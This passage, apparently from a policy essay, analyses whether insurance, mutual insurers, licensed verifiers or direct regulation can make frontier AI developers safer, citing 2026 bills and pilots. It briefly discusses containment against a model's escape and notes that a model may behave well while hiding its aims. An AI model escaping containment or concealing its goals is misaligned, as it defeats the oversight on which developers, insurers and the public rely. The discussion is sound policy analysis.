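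However, an insurer would require only as much containment as its own losses justified. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of an escape that would cost the insurer $20 million. A $300,000 improvement that halves this chance saves $500,000 in expected claims, so the insurer would require it. A further $10 million improvement that cuts the chance from 2.5 to 0.5 percent saves the insurer only $400,000. The insurer would not require this one, even if reducing the chance of a catastrophe were worth far more than $10 million to everyone else.

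Containment would not stop a user from getting a model's help to make a biological weapon through ordinary questions and answers, because the model would not have to escape or break into anything. Claims from ordinary accidents would not lead an insurer to the right precaution either. An insurer that feared a large claim from a failed attack might demand specialised safeguards, but it might be unable to pay for most of the harm from a successful one. This probably helps explain why specialist standards for AI agents have so far treated this danger briefly.

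Weil's argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes that would begin the same way as common, smaller accidents. Insurers could learn from the smaller accidents and would have a financial reason to prevent them. If a catastrophe has no smaller version that produces claims, someone other than an insurer would have to decide what precautions to require and how much to spend on them.

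## Who must buy cover and who enforces the standard

An insurer's conditions bind only the companies that need its policy. Mill owners put up with the factory mutuals' demand for sprinklers because membership saved them so much money. Many British boiler owners bought no cover, so insurers did not inspect their boilers. Frontier AI developers are more like the boiler owners, because American law does not require them to insure against the harm their models might do and the largest can pay most claims themselves.

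### Where the need comes from

Lenders create much of the demand for property insurance. A bank that lends on a building loses its security if the building burns, so it requires the owner to insure it. Business customers can also require their suppliers to insure, and CSIS says they routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they have the right cover.

Oil shipping shows how strong this pressure can be. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance against spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted because the ships could not unload. Because ports turned away uninsured ships, governments could use insurance for a purpose unrelated to safety.

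Liability law gives people a reason to want insurance, because they may have to pay for harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticized that group for implying that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. They think insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability insurer pays only what a court could make its customer pay, so if the law doesn't hold a developer liable, its insurer has no reason to inspect it. Europe has moved away from clearer liability for AI. Tech Policy Press reports that the European Commission withdrew a directive meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

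Many scholars favour holding companies that sell AI strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. They argue that such proof will usually be impossible because nobody can explain how the system reached its decision. In The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that they have overlooked that wider liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate injuries through insurance. This is a reason to limit strict liability to harms where prevention matters most, but insurers still need companies to face some liability.

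Governments can also require people to insure. Massachusetts did so for car owners in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Whoever demands the cover influences what the insurer cares about. A bank wants to protect the property securing its loan and may not mind what happens to the neighbours, whereas compulsory liability laws usually exist to protect outsiders.

### Workers' compensation

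Workers' compensation is probably the best American example of a law that created customers for insurers and gave them a reason to prevent harm. Before it, an injured worker usually had to prove that the employer had been careless. In the 1910s most states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Employers generally had to buy insurance or show that they could pay the claims themselves. Because insurers could no longer avoid a claim by blaming a co-worker, they needed lawyers less and safety engineers more.

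Injuries were also common enough for insurers to learn from them. A factory with 2,000 workers might have dozens of claims a year, so its insurer could find out fairly quickly whether a new machine guard had helped. The premium depends on payroll. The insurer bases it on the employer's estimate, then corrects it at the end of the year. Weil would use the same method for AI developers whose activities change during a policy.

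Trout calls these laws remarkably successful. He reports that once employers were clearly liable, insurers' inspectors and engineers began work, and better technology and safety practices halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945, a fall of about 3.6 percent a year.

We can't tell from the halving how much insurers contributed. The period begins more than a decade after the first of these laws, so we can't see whether injuries fell when employers became liable. It also includes the Depression and the Second World War, which changed who worked in factories, how experienced they were and how hard the factories ran. Many factories were replacing overhead shafts and belts with electric motors on each machine, which removed one source of injuries whether or not an insurer had asked for the change. The laws also gave every employer a reason to prevent injuries, including large companies that paid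 claims themselves instead of buying insurance.

States passed their laws in different years, so a better test would compare injuries in the same industry in states with and without a law. Isolating the insurers' effect would also require comparing insured employers with similar ones that paid their own claims. Without such comparisons, the halving is better evidence for clear liability than for insurance.

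### Developers that can do without cover

A large company can insure itself through a captive. Google and Microsoft do, and CSIS says Meta has used one for some of its cyber and platform risks. A captive has tax and regulatory advantages, but CSIS calls it a "balance sheet partition" rather than a real insurance product.

Suppose a developer pays its captive insurer $40 million a year, and after three years a court orders the developer to pay $500 million. The captive has about $120 million, so the developer must pay the rest. All the money comes from the same group of companies, so no outsider had a financial reason to check the developer's safety. If the captive had bought $200 million of reinsurance, the reinsurer would have had a reason to check, but only because of the $200 million it could lose.

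Trout therefore thinks that a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent company. A captive also does nothing about problems that developers share, such as the damage one company's accident could do to every developer's reputation. He expects the largest companies to choose captives if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, which would leave smaller developers without cover or paying exorbitant premiums.

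Other developers may pay claims with their investors' money. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting investors' funds aside for this. A company that bears all its losses has no moral hazard from insurance, so paying its own claims is not in itself bad for safety. The problem is harm that the company could not pay for, and investors won't necessarily insist on cover for that either, because they can lose no more than they invested.

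### Pressure from business users

Companies that use AI depend on insurance more than AI developers do. In a Geneva Association survey of insurance buyers in six large countries, cited by CSIS, more than 90 percent said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. A small software company whose customers demand proof of insurance can't replace its insurer with a captive, an insurance company that it owns itself.

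In principle, insurers could influence AI developers through the businesses that use their models. An insurer could charge a business less if it used a model that had passed some test. Demand for the electrical laboratory's label reached manufacturers in a similar way, through contractors and dealers.

A discount would probably be too small to matter, though. Suppose a business pays a developer $500,000 a year for a model and its AI insurance costs $40,000. A 25 percent discount for using the safer model is worth $10,000, or 2 percent of what it pays the developer. If a rival model does the same work for 5 percent less, the business saves $25,000 by choosing the rival. Refusing cover would be far more effective, since a business without insurance might lose its own customers. But an insurer that refused alone would lose the business to a competing insurer.

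The business also has little bargaining power over the developer. According to CSIS, even large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of developers offer frontier models. CSIS cites a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that most businesses face standard contracts that move liability away from the large developers. After paying a claim, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it generally has no better rights than its customer. If the customer's contract limits the developer's liability to a year of fees, the insurer can recover no more than that from the developer.

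Even if pressure from business users' insurers did reach developers, it would mostly concern problems that cost those users money. The insurers would want models that leak less data and invent fewer facts. They would have much less reason to ask whether a model could help someone attack a third party, unless a court might hold the business user responsible.

### Would insurers spread a proven alignment method?

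Alignment researchers look for ways to train AI systems to reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Some people hope that if researchers find a method that works, insurers will make it standard everywhere, because no insurer would want to cover a developer that did not use it. This hope has some historical support, since insurers helped to spread automatic sprinklers and multi-factor authentication, which they did not invent.

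An underwriter would first need proof that the alignment method works and that the developer has used it properly on the model in question. Both were easy to check for sprinklers, because an insurer could count the fires they put out and an inspector could look at the ceiling and test the water supply. But a model may behave well either because the method worked or because the model is hiding its aims. The underwriter would therefore need evidence beyond the model's behaviour, such as a reliable way to read its aims from its internal workings, as well as access to the developer's training records. Insurers would find it hard to write a method into a policy if outsiders had no way to check it, even if its inventors were convinced it worked.

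The method must also be worth adopting at the price the insurer offers. Let p₀ be the yearly probability of a large loss without the method and p₁ the probability with it. K is the amount of cover, C is the cost of applying the method, and G is the profit the developer gives up by releasing its models later. If the premium matches expected claims, a lower premium alone will persuade the developer only if

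(p₀ − p₁) × K > C + G

Suppose the method lowers the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent a year but delays a release by a month, which costs $200 million in profit. With $300 million of cover, the amount OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, the premium would fall by only $3 million a year. With $10 billion of cover, it would fall by $100 million a year, so the method would pay for itself in two years if it cost nothing else to apply. But if a rival used the month to win customers permanently, the delay could cost far more than a month's profit.

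If a developer can't operate without insurance, insurers can refuse to cover it unless it adopts the safety method. The premium saving then matters much less, because the developer has to adopt the method or leave the business. The factory mutuals used such refusals to get sprinklers into mills whose owners might otherwise have waited.

This leaves the developers that buy no cover. A government could require them to buy it, but only within its jurisdiction. Even within one country, American states took 90 years to get from the first national boiler code to near-universal boiler laws. China also uses insurance as industrial policy, according to CSIS, and has recently announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier to get so that businesses adopt AI faster. Chinese insurers may therefore hesitate to refuse cover to a large developer.

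Following the example of the oil ports, a country with a large market could demand proof of insurance from any developer that sells there, wherever it trained the model. The requirement would not cover developers that keep a model for their own use, or people who download a model and run it themselves.

Insurers would have the most influence over whether developers adopt a safety method if it was proven but expensive. Developers would probably adopt a cheap method that made models more useful anyway. If a method required them to slow down a great deal, the premium would have to be enormous or the insurance compulsory to get them to adopt it.

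### Who pays when the assessor is wrong

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Trout would prefer them to form a mutual insurer. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball favour government-licensed private verifiers, while Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to regulate developers directly. Under any of these plans, an assessor will sometimes approve a developer that then causes a disaster.

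| Proposal | Who judges the developer | Who pays if the judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Its insurer | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer |
| Mutual | An insurer that developers own together | All the members through the mutual, up to its limit, then the developer |
| Licensed verifiers | A private company with a government licence | The developer if it is liable, and the verifier only if the law allows claims against it |
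| Direct regulation | A public agency | The developer if it is liable, but not normally the agency |

Victims bear whatever remains, unless the government decides to help them.

**Compulsory insurance.** Weil's plan puts the most outside money at risk on the assessor's judgment. The insurer could still hire an independent firm to evaluate the developer, but that firm would answer to the insurer, which would lose money if the evaluation were wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has also called for compulsory insurance like that for nuclear power.

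Setting the minimum cover is harder than Weil suggests. An insurer pays nothing above its policy limit, so officials who choose the limit also decide which disasters the insurer will take into account. They would have to estimate how much harm an AI model could do.

They would also have to consider how much cover insurers were willing to sell. If the law required $10 billion and nobody offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford its premium, the system is working. That argument is good if the premium is high because the developer is dangerous, but weaker if insurers lack capital or can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, since both would have to stop.

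Trout's mutual would be a non-profit insurer that charged members according to their risk and activity and paid for safety research that benefited them all. Suppose five developers share every loss equally, and one can save $100 million by skipping a precaution that would prevent $150 million of expected losses. It would bear only $30 million of those losses, so it would gain $70 million overall. The other four would bear $120 million, so they have good reason to have that developer inspected or to raise its premium by the full $150 million.

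The members would have less reason to protect everyone else. If a disaster would cost the mutual $5 billion and the public $500 billion, they might all reject a precaution as too expensive because they were counting only the $5 billion. Trout argues that no single member could control the mutual's board, which would make the mutual more independent than a captive. With five members, though, three could control the board, and all five might prefer to avoid a long delay.

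If developers do not form a mutual, Trout suggests the government could require cover for catastrophes and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company, like the pool that covers American reactors. He expects this to lead to higher premiums and worse relations with developers, but it would not depend on developers volunteering.

**Licensed verifiers.** Hadfield calls her version of this idea "regulatory markets". Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, and developers would have to pay private regulators that competed to achieve them. Ball compares his version to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The argument for competition is that verifiers could improve their tests without waiting for a new law. Weil compares verifiers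 to credit-rating agencies, which were under pressure to be lenient when banks paid them to grade their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

The main American bill of this kind would make verifiers accountable mostly through their licences. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a lawsuit against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed would require death or serious injury, and clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier that met its legal obligations and followed the official guidance could not be guilty of such misconduct. Companies that lost only property could not sue. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a liability shield for verifiers in the draft that preceded the bill.

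One practical argument for the immunity is that a small firm of evaluators could not pay for a disaster, and might not take the work if one mistake could ruin it. The firm could still lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Losing the licence is a real penalty for a firm with no other business. But the penalty is the same whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, and it depends on officials being willing to admit that they licensed the wrong firm.

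The verifier would also find the standard difficult to apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing both by size and probability. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model should fail. Verifiers could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten, and a developer would have reason to hire one with a lower estimate.

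Under CSIS's proposal, licensed verifiers would inspect companies' AI controls against agreed standards, and insurers would use the results to decide what to cover. Insurers could stop relying on a verifier whose clients caused too many losses, much as fire insurers could have stopped relying on the electrical laboratory's label. Weil goes further and proposes amending the FRONTIER Act to tie verification to compulsory insurance.

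A government agency's greatest advantage over an insurer is that it can regulate developers that buy no insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff argue for compulsory reporting and testing, and point to a change of approach in California. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards.

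Officials do not lose their own money when they misjudge a developer, although they may lose their jobs or their agency's reputation. They may also lack expertise, and CSIS argues that laws on new technology have often been out of date by the time legislatures passed them. But CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and have no duty to consider harm beyond their own losses. A public agency can consider harm that no insurer would pay for. Federal locomotive inspectors showed that an agency can enforce a standard well if it has authority and a budget.

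### Bills and pilots in 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte of California introduced on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, as of September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

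The bill would require a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would have to give its verifier access to its staff, systems and unredacted records, and the verifier would report at least every six months. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. Developers below the threshold would have lighter duties and could train an equally dangerous model without a verifier.

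In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. But the bill would also regulate AI directly in some cases, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first suspension could last up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. Insurers could not suspend a model, just as boiler insurers could not shut down a boiler.

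The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on reporting, audits and verification for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the bill targets. Generally applicable state laws would remain in force, so victims could presumably still sue a developer under ordinary liability law.

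According to Weil, Connecticut has gone further than any other state with private verifiers. In spring 2026 it passed a law creating a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed in 2026. It would have protected developers from liability claims if they met standards set by a private body that the state's attorney general had accredited. Weil objects that such a shield gives a developer a reason to do only what earns the certificate. The shield would also have weakened developers' need for insurance, and so insurers' reason to look for dangers the certificate missed. The FRONTIER Act's immunity protects the verifier rather than the developer.

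### Agreements among rivals

A mutual would bring competing developers together to decide which precautions each must take. That could make them safer, but they could also use a safety standard to keep out a newcomer or agree to release products more slowly. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which let insurers keep cooperating after 1945, would protect a mutual from much of federal antitrust law. The Act does not protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

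The protection may not cover everything a mutual would want to do. The act exempts the business of insurance, and it plainly helps insurers that pool claims data or work out premiums together. An agreement among developers to delay training a new model looks less like insurance, even if they make it through an insurer they own. Trout suggests that the government could encourage a mutual by signalling that it would not challenge the arrangement. That would reassure developers about the government, but a competitor or customer might still sue.

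Ordinary insurers would face a similar difficulty in making an alignment method universal. One insurer can refuse to cover developers that don't use the method, but it may lose them to a rival. If all the insurers agreed to refuse, those developers couldn't get cover elsewhere, but the agreement might count as a boycott. A law that required the method, or that required insurance only from companies meeting an agreed standard, would give insurers the same power without a private agreement.
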